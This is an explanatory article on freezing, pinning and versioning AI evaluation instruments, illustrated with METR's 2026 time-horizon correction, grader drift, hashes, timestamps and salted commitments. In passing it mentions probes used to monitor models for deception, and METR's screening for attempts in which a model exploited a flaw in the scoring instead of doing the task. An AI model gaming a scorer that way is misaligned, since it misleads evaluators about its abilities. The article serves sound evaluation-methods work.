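# Versioning and freezing measurement instruments in AI evaluation and probing research

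## What is a measurement instrument in AI evaluation, and why keep it fixed?

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI model can do, or tends to do, by giving it tasks and scoring the results. Companies use the scores to decide whether a model is ready for release, and researchers and governments use them to track how models change over time. Many of these models are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and write replies to written prompts. Much of the scoring is automatic. A program sends test questions to the model and collects the answers, then other software, often a second LLM, scores them.

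That software is a measurement instrument, like a thermometer or a school exam. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take the term from the social sciences, where it refers to the procedures and artifacts researchers use to obtain measurements of a concept. In their running example, the concept is a definition of text that demeans social groups. The instrument might be human readers with written guidelines and a rule for counting, and the measurement is the count for one system's outputs. Two teams can agree on the concept but build different instruments and get different counts.

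In AI evaluation, the instrument is everything that turns a model's behaviour or internal state into a score: the test items, the prompts that present them, the grader, any thresholds, and the code that applies them. Wallach and colleagues also include the rules for adding up scores. However, it is more practical to treat code that only summarises recorded scores as separate analysis code, because anyone can later correct a mistaken average from the same records.

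### Four kinds of instrument

A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. MASK, for example, tests whether a language model contradicts its beliefs under pressure to lie. The edition in Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks, has 1,000 items. Some benchmarks require no judgement to score. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions, and a program compares each answer with a key.

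A classifier sorts inputs into categories, usually by computing a number and comparing it with a threshold. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's classifier for harmful content, gives the example of a frame from a war film. The classifier gives the frame a violence score of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags it. The threshold is as much a part of the instrument as the classifier, because a user who acted only on scores above 0.9 would let the same frame through.

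A grader is a person or a model that scores answers, and evaluators need one wherever no answer key can exist. For example, a grader might read a chatbot's reply to a message about self-harm and decide whether the reply is safe. A language model that does this is also called an LLM judge. Graders usually work from a rubric, a written list of scoring levels with the criteria for each. Model graders get replaced like other software. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, used a panel of judge models in version 1.0, and since version 1.2 it has used an evaluator that MLCommons trained itself.

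A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to 2016 work on what information researchers could decode from a model's internal states. Researchers have since used probes as safety monitors, including some meant to detect signs of deception. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) computes a harm score at each token (a word or piece of a word), so an operator can step in when the score passes an alert threshold.

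The four overlap. A benchmark often contains a grader, and a probe is a classifier with an unusual input. The separate names are still useful because the instruments fail in different ways. For instance, a grader can mark answers from any model, but a probe depends on the internals of the model it reads.

### What a score depends on

A score depends on the model, on the instrument and on chance. In the simplest case the three add up:

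score = level of the model + effect of the instrument + chance

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of randomness in evaluation results. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and the evaluators could have drawn other, equally good questions. The first source remains even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words, partly because of how providers batch requests. To illustrate the second, Wang imagines a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two is no evidence that the second model is better, even if both models would repeat every answer exactly.

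The instrument's effect behaves differently, and an example with invented numbers shows how. A laboratory tests model A and records a score of 60 out of 100. Some months later it tests the successor, model B. By then it has switched to a newer grader, which gives B a score of 70, and the laboratory reports a gain of 10 points. Suppose someone now fills in the two missing scores, and leave chance aside for the moment:

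| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 66 |
| Model B | 64 | 70 |

B scores 4 points higher than A under either grader, and both models score 6 points higher under the new grader than under the old one. The laboratory compared A's score under the old grader with B's score under the new one, so 4 points of its 10-point gain came from the model and 6 from the grader. Nobody could have worked this out from the scores of 60 and 70 alone. If the new grader had instead been 6 points stricter than the old one, B would have scored 58, and the laboratory would have reported a 2-point loss even though B is the better model.

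Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this the evaluator-replacement ambiguity. The clearest example is the top row of the table, where A's score rises from 60 to 66 although A's answers are unchanged.

A larger test reduces sampling error but not the 6 points that come from the grader. By a rule of thumb in Wang's paper, the standard error of the difference between two models on the same N questions is about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share of correct answers. At 60 per cent correct, that is 4.9 points with 100 questions, so a 4-point gain could easily be luck. With 10,000 questions the standard error falls to about half a point, but the laboratory then has a very precise estimate of 10 points when the true gain is 4. Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that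 error from the choice of grader and prompt does not shrink as items are added, so error bars that omit it become more misleading as the test grows.

In the example, the new grader raises both models' scores by the same amount, so subtracting that amount would correct them. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, treat an equal shift as the simplest of three possible changes. A new grader can also reverse the order of some answers or give nearly all of them the same score, and subtraction can't correct either change.

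### Drift and random variation

Drift is a change in the scores that an instrument gives to the same objects. The term comes from metrology, the science of measurement. JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology defines *instrumental drift* as a "continuous or incremental change over time in indication" that comes from the instrument, not from a change in the quantity being measured. Physical instruments tend to drift gradually, as when a spring weakens. Software instruments can also change suddenly, for instance when a provider replaces the model behind a grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a company that tracks its product's average score on a dashboard. The staff assume the grader is fixed and read a falling score as a worse product, but the provider may have changed the grader without telling anyone.

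Random variation is the scatter between repeated runs of an unchanged instrument. It has no lasting direction, and averaging reduces it. Researchers can distinguish it from drift by storing a set of answers and scoring them several times on each occasion. If a grader gives the stored answers 59, 61 and 60 in January and 65, 67 and 66 in June, the differences within each month are random variation, and the 6-point rise in the average is drift. Single scores of 60 in January and 61 in June would not show whether the grader had drifted. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* recommends treating differences within about two standard errors as noise.

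### Freezing, pinning and versioning

To freeze an instrument is to fix it at a stated time and allow no change without a new version. To pin a component is to name one exact version of it rather than use a label that can later refer to a different one. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the classifier that flagged the film frame, lists both a moving label, "omni-moderation-latest", and a dated version, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26". The difference matters because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. The label "chat-latest", which refers to a language model, also moves. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records on 24 November that the company had just updated it and would keep doing so regularly. If an evaluator writes such a label into a frozen settings file, the model it refers to can still change.

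Versioning means giving each state of an instrument its own label and recording which version produced each score. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* labels each version with a number and a letter. The number goes up when a change could make results non-comparable, such as a change to the data, the prompts or the scoring logic. The letter changes when only the commands for running the task have changed. Scores from versions 3-A and 3-B are therefore comparable, while scores from 3-A and 4-A may not be, so a score without a version is an incomplete record. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) similarly describes benchmark results as "versioned events, not timeless labels".

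A team can follow one of these practices without following the others. A team that pins every component but changes the pins each week has not frozen anything, even if it keeps excellent records. If a team announces a freeze but leaves one component on a moving label, that component can change without anyone noticing. Versioning allows any amount of change, as long as each change gets a new label. Two files with the same label may still differ, which a team can check by comparing their hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file.

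Preregistration fixes the plan for using a frozen instrument. It is a dated record of hypotheses, measures and analyses, made before anyone sees the results. Without it, a researcher who has seen the scores can choose, perhaps unintentionally, the grader or threshold that gives the result they prefer. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, counts preregistration as best practice and describes it as approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before work with the tested model begins.

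### Comparability against correction

The case for keeping a measurement instrument fixed predates language models. In 1986 the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks the performance of American schoolchildren, produced reading results far below those of 1984 for 9- and 17-year-olds. Officials doubted the decline, withheld the results and tested again in 1988, when reading scores were back at their 1984 level. The likely cause was that the assessors had put the 1984 questions in a different context (Rothman, 1990, *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*). Nobody had thought of the new arrangement as a new test. The official analysis ended with the maxim "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The NAAIMES guide applies the same principle to AI. Evaluators may sometimes adapt prompts to a model to see its best performance, but they should always use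 the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for all the models they compare.

The maxim has a drawback, however, because a frozen instrument keeps its mistakes. Imagine a benchmark of 100 questions with three wrong answers in its key. A model that answers every question correctly scores only 97, and a model that gives the key's wrong answers can score higher. Subtracting one model's score from another's does not cancel these errors. A model that answers half the questions correctly might lose one or two points to the faulty key, while a perfect model loses three, so the benchmark understates the progress between them.

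Frozen instruments also become less useful as models and their training data change, even if the instruments have not drifted and still give every old answer the same score. Models improve until nearly all of them score close to the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them, which evaluators call saturation. Test questions end up in the text that developers use to train new models. A grader that its makers checked only on short answers may have to mark long ones.

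Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, describes this as a basic dilemma of the American assessment, which had to measure change while responding to advances in curriculum and testing. The programme eventually ran two assessments side by side, one to track long-term trends and one that could change. Similarly, AI evaluators who correct an instrument can either keep the old version and run new models on it, or rerun older models on the corrected version, which Inspect Evals calls backfilling. In the laboratory's case, the scores are 60 and 64 on the old version and 66 and 70 on the corrected one, a gain of 4 points either way.

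Both options take time and money, and backfilling requires access to the older model or at least its stored answers. Stored answers are enough if only the grader has changed, because the new grader can mark them. New questions or prompts require running the older model again.

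## Which parts must be frozen, and which may go on changing?

The instrument covers the steps of an evaluation from the test question to the recorded score, and these are the ones to freeze. The later steps, which turn recorded scores into a number on a chart, are analysis code. This code can keep improving without any new measurement, although researchers' choices in some of it can change the result.

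### From test item to chart

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) describes, from end to end, an evaluation using Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares two other models' answers to the same prompt. Yorke kept 500 prompts fixed, along with the answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge saw each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and gave one of five verdicts each time. Code called a parser found the verdict in each reply, and the verdict was then converted to a number from −2 to 2. Yorke averaged the two numbers for each prompt and counted a positive average as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, zero as a tie and a negative average as a loss.

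| Step | In this evaluation | What a change alters | What evaluators must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test item | One of 500 prompts | Answers and scores | Run the models again |
| Prompt | The text sent to the tested models | Answers and scores | Run the models again |
| Model output | The two stored answers | Scores | Grade the new answers |
| Grader | GPT-4.1 and its instructions | Scores | Grade the stored answers again |
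| Parser | Code that finds the verdict | Scores | Parse the stored replies again |
| Threshold | An average above zero is a win | Win, tie or loss for each prompt | Recompute from stored verdicts |
| Exclusion rule | Drop prompts that lack a verdict | Which scores count | Recompute the summary |
| Aggregation | Average on a scale from 0 to 100 | The headline number | Recompute the summary |
| Chart | A leaderboard | Only the presentation | Redraw it |

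In a multiple-choice test the parser comes earlier, because it reads the tested model's own answer before a program compares it with the key.

The last column lists three kinds of work. Re-running an evaluation means having the model produce new outputs. Re-scoring means applying a grader, parser or threshold to stored outputs and recording the new scores. Re-analysing means computing a new summary from existing scores.

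Re-analysis normally gives the same number every time, but re-scoring with a language model often doesn't. Yorke ran the default judge three times in one day, with the version pinned and the temperature set to zero, and got overall scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50. Between any two runs, an average of 21.2 per cent of prompts changed between win, tie and loss. These changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the overall score. A laboratory that deletes its item-level scores therefore can't expect to recover them by grading the same answers again.

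### Why store everything append-only?

In an append-only store, researchers can add records but can't overwrite or delete them. If they store the model's replies this way and later find a bug in the parser, they can run the corrected parser on the old replies and keep both sets of scores. If they had saved only the final percentages, they would have to run the evaluation again, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model by then.

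Yuchen Zhu built such a record for *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The record runs from prompts to raw outputs, then to scores from a particular judge version, and finally to processed records and summary tables. Each stage reads from the one before it and never alters it, so a reader can trace any figure in a table back to the outputs behind it.

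Zhu used the chain to study two sorts of change. The first was in the prompts to the models that wrote the outputs. Each output had to contain three sections, and judges found this structure broken in 8 of 48 gradings when the prompt spelled out the format and in 34 of 48 when the prompt only implied it. A comparison like this requires re-running the models.

The other change was to the judge's prompt. Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight stored Gemini outputs under three versions of its instructions. Under the first, all eight failed on structure and the average total was 0 out of 10. Under the second, none failed and the average was 8, and under the third the average was 10. Eight outputs are too few to show how large such effects usually are, but they show that editing a judge's prompt can change the instrument completely. Zhu advises evaluators to pin judge versions and never to pool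 scores across them.

How much detail to keep depends on the questions someone may ask later. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitoring system for search and recommendation that adds a line to a history file for each strategy on every run. The line records the time, the judge's identity, the mean and median scores, the number of pairs scored and the share of pairs at or below an alert threshold. From this file alone, a reader could notice a falling average but couldn't work out how many alerts a different threshold would have caused, because that requires each pair's score.

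The record should also show what the parser did. Some pipelines have a fallback rule that supplies a verdict when the parser can't find one. Yang and colleagues found that debate between judges can shift their decisions substantially, but without logs of the parser and the fallback, researchers can't tell whether a shift came from the debate or the code.

### METR's correction of March 2026

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, reports as its main result for each AI model a 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its analysis code, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent even though the models' recorded attempts had not changed.

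Alexander Barry explained the mistake in a research note for METR later that month. The suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each model tried each task several times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. METR then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success p on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the model's 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The program was supposed to find the h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable, by maximising the log-likelihood. Each task had a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size, so that large families would not dominate.

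Until the correction, however, the program maximised something else:

C × log-likelihood − β², with C = 10

Statisticians call the extra term regularisation and often add it on purpose, to stop a curve from following noise too closely. Here it penalised steep slopes, so all the curves came out slightly too flat.

An example with invented numbers shows why this mattered most for strong models. Suppose a model passes 70 per cent of its attempts at three-hour tasks, and the fitted curve has to go through that point because much of the data lies nearby. With a slope of 0.6, the curve falls to 50 per cent at 12.3 hours. With a flatter slope of 0.55, it falls to 50 per cent at 14.0 hours, but the 80 per cent horizon drops from 73 minutes to 68.

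Strong models passed most of the tasks in the suite, so their 50% point lay near the long end, where few tasks constrained the curve. The penalty flattened the curve, which moved that point to a longer task length. Most tasks were too long for weak models, so flattening the curve moved their 50% point to a shorter length. Models in between had plenty of tasks on both sides of their 50% point, so it hardly moved. Removing the penalty therefore lowered the horizons of the newest models and had less effect on those of earlier ones. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes.

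METR made this small correction by raising C from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it too small to matter. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes the estimates, lists the correction in a dated log and links to the analysis code and raw data. The correction required no new evaluations, which typically take METR at least one to two weeks per model.

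METR's November 2026 update was a different kind of change. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). New tasks change the instrument, and re-analysing old attempts cannot show how a model would have done on tasks it never tried.

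### How much does the choice of curve matter?

The penalty was a mistake, but METR's note also examined choices that competent analysts could disagree about, such as the use of a logistic curve. The curve implies that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. Because these failures are very improbable under a steep curve, the program fits a flatter one, which raises the 50% horizon.

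Barry showed this by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The altered record was better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The two horizons are linked because both are calculated from the same two-parameter curve. METR (2026) had pointed out in January that improving on hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon.

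The note compares about ten alternatives. One uses the same slope for every model, another caps the chance of success at 99.5 per cent, and several simply smooth the observed success rates. For Opus 4.6, the highest estimate of the 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the 80% estimates differed by a factor of two. Other changes to the analysis had smaller or less certain effects:

| Change to the analysis | Recent models' 50% horizon | Recent models' 80% horizon |
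|---|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Cap task lengths at 8 hours | Down 10–15% | Smaller effect |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | Down about 30% (possibly 0–60%) | Up about 20% (possibly 0–50%) |
| Drop the family weights, or the shortest tasks | Under 10% | Under 10% |

Barry concluded that most of these choices keep the estimates within METR's published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. The tasks the suite happened to contain were a larger source of uncertainty.

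That reassurance does not hold for every model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models without any new runs. They let difficulty rise unevenly with task length and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the estimates changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's original 95 per cent intervals. Their two statistical models also predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures they tried, which gives some reason to prefer their estimates.

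These choices affect the growth trend less than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took account of failed human attempts when estimating how long each task takes people. This raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Forecasts are less secure, since *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes four statistical models that fit the same data about equally well and agree about the past but disagree strongly about the future.

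### A test for the steps in between

Parsers, thresholds, exclusions and weights are hard to classify. They often sit in the same files as the charts, and a programmer may edit them just as casually. If someone could choose between two versions of this code after seeing which result each produces, researchers should fix the choice before they see any results, however the code is classified.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives 10 replies that the parser can't read. If the evaluators count those replies as wrong, the model scores 60 per cent. If they exclude them, it scores 60 out of 90, or 67 per cent. A second model that scores 63 per cent with no unreadable replies beats the first only if unreadable replies count as wrong. Both rules are easy to defend, so evaluators who see the results under each rule before choosing one can pick the winner.

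The threshold for a win can also affect results. In Yorke's evaluation, an answer that won narrowly in one order and tied in the other averaged half a point and counted as a win. Counting these cases as ties lowered the disagreement between unchanged runs from 21.2 to 19.3 per cent. The difference is small, but the treatment of ties could matter more in another setup. When Yorke asked the judge for a verdict without any reasoning, and dropped some related instructions, ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 per cent of prompts.

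Exclusions can depend on people's judgment as well as on code. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag attempts in which a model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide whether to change their scores. This is re-scoring, although it happens just before the analysis. If reviewers already know how each decision affects a model's horizon, they could unintentionally be stricter with one model than another. Writing down the criteria and hiding model names from reviewers would reduce that risk.

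The choice of weights determines what the average describes. Nguyen and Fithian compare three schemes. The average describes performance on a typical task if every task has equal weight, and on a typical kind of task if every family has equal weight. METR's square-root rule lies between the two.

Other edits, such as a new colour scheme or a faster way of computing the same average, pass the test because they don't change the numbers. Researchers can check the faster code by running the old and new versions on the stored scores and confirming that the results match.

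### Why analysis code needs a plan

METR's penalty term belonged to the analysis, but it fails this test because someone comparing C = 10 with C = 100,000 could see which value gave recent models longer horizons. METR was correcting an error and published the change, but a laboratory with a preferred answer could misuse the same freedom without changing its instrument. Language models make it easy to try many analyses. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents with different methodological preferences reached different but defensible conclusions from the same data.

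A developer who repeats a frozen evaluation can still choose which run to report. In Yorke's three unchanged runs, GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models, so a developer could truthfully report 7th place and leave out the other two results. A plan can prevent this by fixing in advance the number of runs and how to combine them.

For a study like METR's, the plan would also name the curve, the weights, the exclusions and the treatment of missing scores. Researchers who don't yet know which curve will fit best can commit to a rule for choosing one. Barry and Nguyen and Fithian both judged curves by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A team can set this rule before it knows which model will benefit, provided it also names the measure of error.

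Sometimes several analyses will remain equally good. Yorke recommends choosing a small set of alternative judge setups in advance and reporting how each changes the overall score and the individual outcomes. The same approach would work for curves. If researchers find a real bug after freezing the plan, they should fix it, record the fix as a change to the plan, and publish the results from both versions of the code.

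## What does a hash prove about an instrument, and what does it leave open?

A frozen instrument is a set of files, and anyone with access to them can still change a threshold or fix a typo. Hashes make such changes easy to notice. A hash that still matches the one on record is very strong evidence that the file is unchanged.

A hash alone does not support three further claims that researchers often want to make: that the file existed by a certain date, that they did not draw up other plans and discard them, and that the instrument still behaves as it did.

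### How a hash works

SHA-256 is a fixed calculation that turns any file, from a single letter to a model of many gigabytes, into a 256-bit number, usually printed as 64 characters. It requires no password, so everyone who has the same file gets the same result. The hash of a file containing only the letter A begins 559aead0, and the hash for the letter B begins df7e70e5. The two hashes have no visible relation, even though a computer stores the letters almost identically.

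SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible hashes. Two different files could share one, but nobody has published such a pair. The only known practical way to recover a file from its hash is to guess files and hash each guess.

### Building a manifest

Suppose a team wants to freeze a benchmark with a model grader and a probe, starting with the test items. The same 100 questions in a different order give a different hash, and so does the same text with Windows line endings. To keep such differences from changing the hash, the team first writes the items in a canonical form, with one agreed order, text encoding and layout. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) used canonical JSON files. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) specified its format down to the byte, so that two independently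 written programs would compute the same hashes.

The team then adds the other components:

| Component | What the manifest records | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Hash of the canonical file | Images and other attachments |
| Prompts and rubric | Hash of each text | The template that combines them with an item |
| Grader weights | Hash of every weight file | Settings files stored beside the weights |
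| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | Hash of its files | The template that marks each speaker's turn |
| Probe | Hash of its weights, the layer it reads and the hash of the model it reads | Whether layer numbers start at 0 or 1 |
| Threshold | The exact number | Whether a score equal to the threshold counts |
| Decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token | Temperature, length limit, random seed | Defaults that apply when a setting is blank |
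| Container image, a package of the software the instrument runs on | Hash of the image | Labels such as "latest", which can move |
| Dependencies (software libraries) | Exact version and hash of each | Libraries that other libraries install |

Finally, the team hashes the manifest itself. The manifest contains all the other hashes, so a change to any listed file would also change this one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) published the hashes of its frozen data table and container image along with its results, so readers could check them.

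A matching hash is no evidence that a file is free of errors. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on numerical values in Norwegian law, reports an audit of its fourth locked version that found an item with a wrong answer in the key and answer formats that the locked scorer could not read. Both problems would have been present even if every hash had matched.

### Checking the manifest at every run

The team can keep the instrument, the recorded scores and the analysis code in three separate folders, with a manifest that covers only the instrument folder. Parsers and exclusion rules belong in that folder too. When someone starts an evaluation, the program hashes each instrument file and compares the result with the manifest. If a hash differs, the program reports which file it belongs to and stops before sending any questions. If they all match, it runs the evaluation and records the manifest's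 hash next to every score. A programmer can then redraw the charts without triggering the check.

Kutlu (2026) used this kind of check in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, a study of how similarly image and language models represent the same scene. The code for the main study will not run if the plan's hash is wrong or the record of the pilot study has changed.

The calibration study that used canonical JSON was stricter. Its code collected data and computed results only when run from one unmodified commit. A commit is a saved version of a project in git, a program that tracks changes to files. The rule also protects the analysis, but it blocks harmless edits.

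*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) shows a mild form of this problem. Each of its logs records which commit the run used and whether any file differed from it. One set of runs is flagged for uncommitted changes, which Bronder thinks most likely came from an unfinished script for reading out the results. If a manifest had covered only the instrument, an edit to that script would not have cast doubt on the runs.

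Strict checks can also raise false alarms. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, published hashes for 15 planning documents. When they hid the authors' names in the copies for reviewers, 6 of the 15 copies failed the check, although all the originals passed. In an experiment on how models turn written theories into programs, Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, had to repeat three parts of a run because a check of stored timestamps timed out. The software marked that whole stage as invalid, even though all 320 samples were complete and all 1,280 data hashes matched. Such cases are a reason to record what failed and why, not only whether the check passed.

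In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) wrote the plan's hash into the plan's header and had software recompute it at every commit. The commit fails if someone edits the plan but leaves the old hash in place. If they update both, it passes, although the project's history will normally show the edit. The check protects well against careless changes but less well against a dishonest researcher, who can rewrite the manifest, the checking program and even the history. Outsiders have more reason to trust the check if someone other than the researcher holds a copy of the hash.

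### When did the file exist?

A hash does not record when a document was written, so a researcher could write a plan today, date it last month and hash it. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this. Their hashes show that the documents have not changed since they were hashed, but only the dates written in them indicate that the plans came before the data.

Other researchers are similarly careful. Kutlu locked the plans only locally and so calls them "analysis plans locked in advance", not preregistration. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists hashes and local file times for its 16 planning documents and offers them "as a record, not as proof". *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes its commit times as self-attested, because the repository was local and git takes commit dates from the author's computer. In *What Does a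 Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) recorded the hash and time of the freeze in the commit itself and registered the last of their four studies with an outside registry.

Researchers can get outside evidence of a date in several ways. A public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or Zenodo stores a file, or just its hash, and records when it arrived. A timestamping authority receives a hash and returns a signed statement of the time, usually in the standard RFC 3161 format. OpenTimestamps, a free service, uses the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that is extremely hard to rewrite, to timestamp hashes. Neither the authority nor OpenTimestamps needs the file itself.

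Researchers can also push a commit, which means copying it to a server that usually belongs to another company. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports doing this for each of its models before running that model on the held-out data. The useful date is the server's record of when the copy arrived. This record is weaker evidence than a registration if the researcher can later delete or overwrite the copy.

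Outside evidence often covers only part of a study. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes with OSF at four milestones, but the evidence for when changes were made between them comes from a private repository. The *norregel* preregistration appeared on Zenodo at 16:18 on 16 October 2026. Its author saved the protocol for running the models twelve minutes later, but only locally, and it became public the next day.

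A timestamp shows only that the plan existed by a certain time. If a team saw the results in May and registered its plan on 1 June, the plan is worthless as a preregistration even though the timestamp is genuine. Readers also need some evidence that the data came after the plan.

Panossian obtained part of that evidence from a public source of random numbers. The experiment compared two ways of presenting the same theory to a model. Panossian sealed the plan on 4 August 2026 with an RFC 3161 timestamp and OpenTimestamps. A later output of the randomness beacon run by NIST, the American standards institute, supplied 16 random bits that decided which items got which presentation. Nobody could have known these bits when Panossian sealed the plan, so nobody could have collected data under that exact assignment beforehand. However, a researcher could still have sent the models undisclosed requests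 earlier and learned from them what to predict.

Bronder relied on the run logs instead. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents and history, so a log that contains the hash must have been written after the commit. In one series, Bronder committed the rules and launched the run 18 seconds later. Bronder argues that faking this order would mean fabricating hours of model output. But someone who controls the logs might only have to edit the line that names the commit, so an outside timestamp would be stronger evidence. Bronder has adopted registration and cryptographic timestamps for the next series.

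Hash records also help researchers admit mistakes. Xu and Chen failed to commit one set of hashes before the first replication call of their fourth study, so they presented all of that study's results as descriptive rather than as confirmation of their hypotheses.

### How can someone commit to a secret test set?

Benchmark owners often keep their questions private so that developers do not train on them. They can still publish a hash of each item, which lets them show later that they have not changed it.

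An ordinary hash does not keep a short answer secret. Suppose the owner publishes a hash that begins df7e70e5 for the answer to a multiple-choice question. Anyone can hash the letters A, B, C and D and see that the answer is B. If the answer is a six-digit number, a laptop can try all the possibilities in about a second.

The usual solution is a salt, a long random string that the owner adds before hashing:

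commitment = SHA-256(salt + answer)

An outsider testing the guess "B" would now have to guess the salt as well. Karamuk and colleagues use 32-byte salts, so there are about 10^77 possibilities. The owner reveals the answer by publishing it with its salt, and anyone can then recompute the hash. The owner can't substitute another answer, because that would require finding a second input with the same hash.

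Each item should have its own salt, because revealing a shared salt with the first item would let outsiders test guesses about the rest. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) uses a separate 16-byte salt for each entry in two lists of predictions about which research topics will grow, so that one prediction can be opened without exposing the others. The owner also has to keep the salts safe, since a commitment can't be opened without its salt.

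A commitment to a private test set does not show that the questions are good, and an owner who chooses which ones to reveal can choose the best. Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol called NoCherry to prevent this. The owner first registers a salted hash of every item with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a randomness beacon publishes an unpredictable number that determines which items the owner must reveal. Any of these that the owner does not reveal counts as a failure.

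The method detects widespread problems much better than isolated ones. A sample of 10 per cent of the items has a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of 50 faulty items, but only a 10 per cent chance of including a single faulty item. The method covers only the items that the owner registered, so it can't show whether the owner left some out.

### Did the researcher discard other plans?

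A researcher about to compare three pairs of models could timestamp eight plans, one for each possible combination of winners, and after seeing the results publish only the plan that got all three right. The published hash would match and the timestamp would be genuine, but the prediction would be meaningless because one of the eight plans was certain to be right.

This is the hardest of the four claims to support, because it requires evidence that something does not exist. A timestamping service that receives only hashes can't identify which of them belong to competing plans for the same study.

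Karamuk and colleagues calculated how much an owner could gain from the same trick with a private benchmark. Take 1,000 items, of which 10 are faulty, and a random sample of 10 per cent. With one commitment, the owner has a 35 per cent chance that no faulty item appears in the sample. An owner who secretly makes five commitments gets five different random samples and can show only the best. The chance of escaping is then

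1 − (1 − 0.35)^5 ≈ 0.88

Their partial remedy is to agree on a name for the audit in advance. Each server accepts only one commitment under that name, and the auditor later asks the servers directly what the owner registered, so the owner can't quietly abandon a bad draw. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest. An owner could still use other names or signing keys, so somebody has to tie the registrations to a real person or organisation. Public append-only logs can also expose repeated attempts if the owner has to use one identity.

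Disclosure is a simpler measure. Gracia leaves the timestamps of withdrawn lists in place and declares each withdrawal in a later manifest. This makes the record more complete, but readers still depend on Gracia to declare everything. Similarly, if a registry shows all the evaluation plans a laboratory has registered, readers can count them, but they can't see plans or trial runs that the laboratory never registered.

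### Why can identical files give different scores?

An instrument can give different scores from one run to the next even when every hash in its manifest matches. Sampling is one cause, but scores can also vary under greedy decoding (temperature zero), where the model always picks the most likely token.

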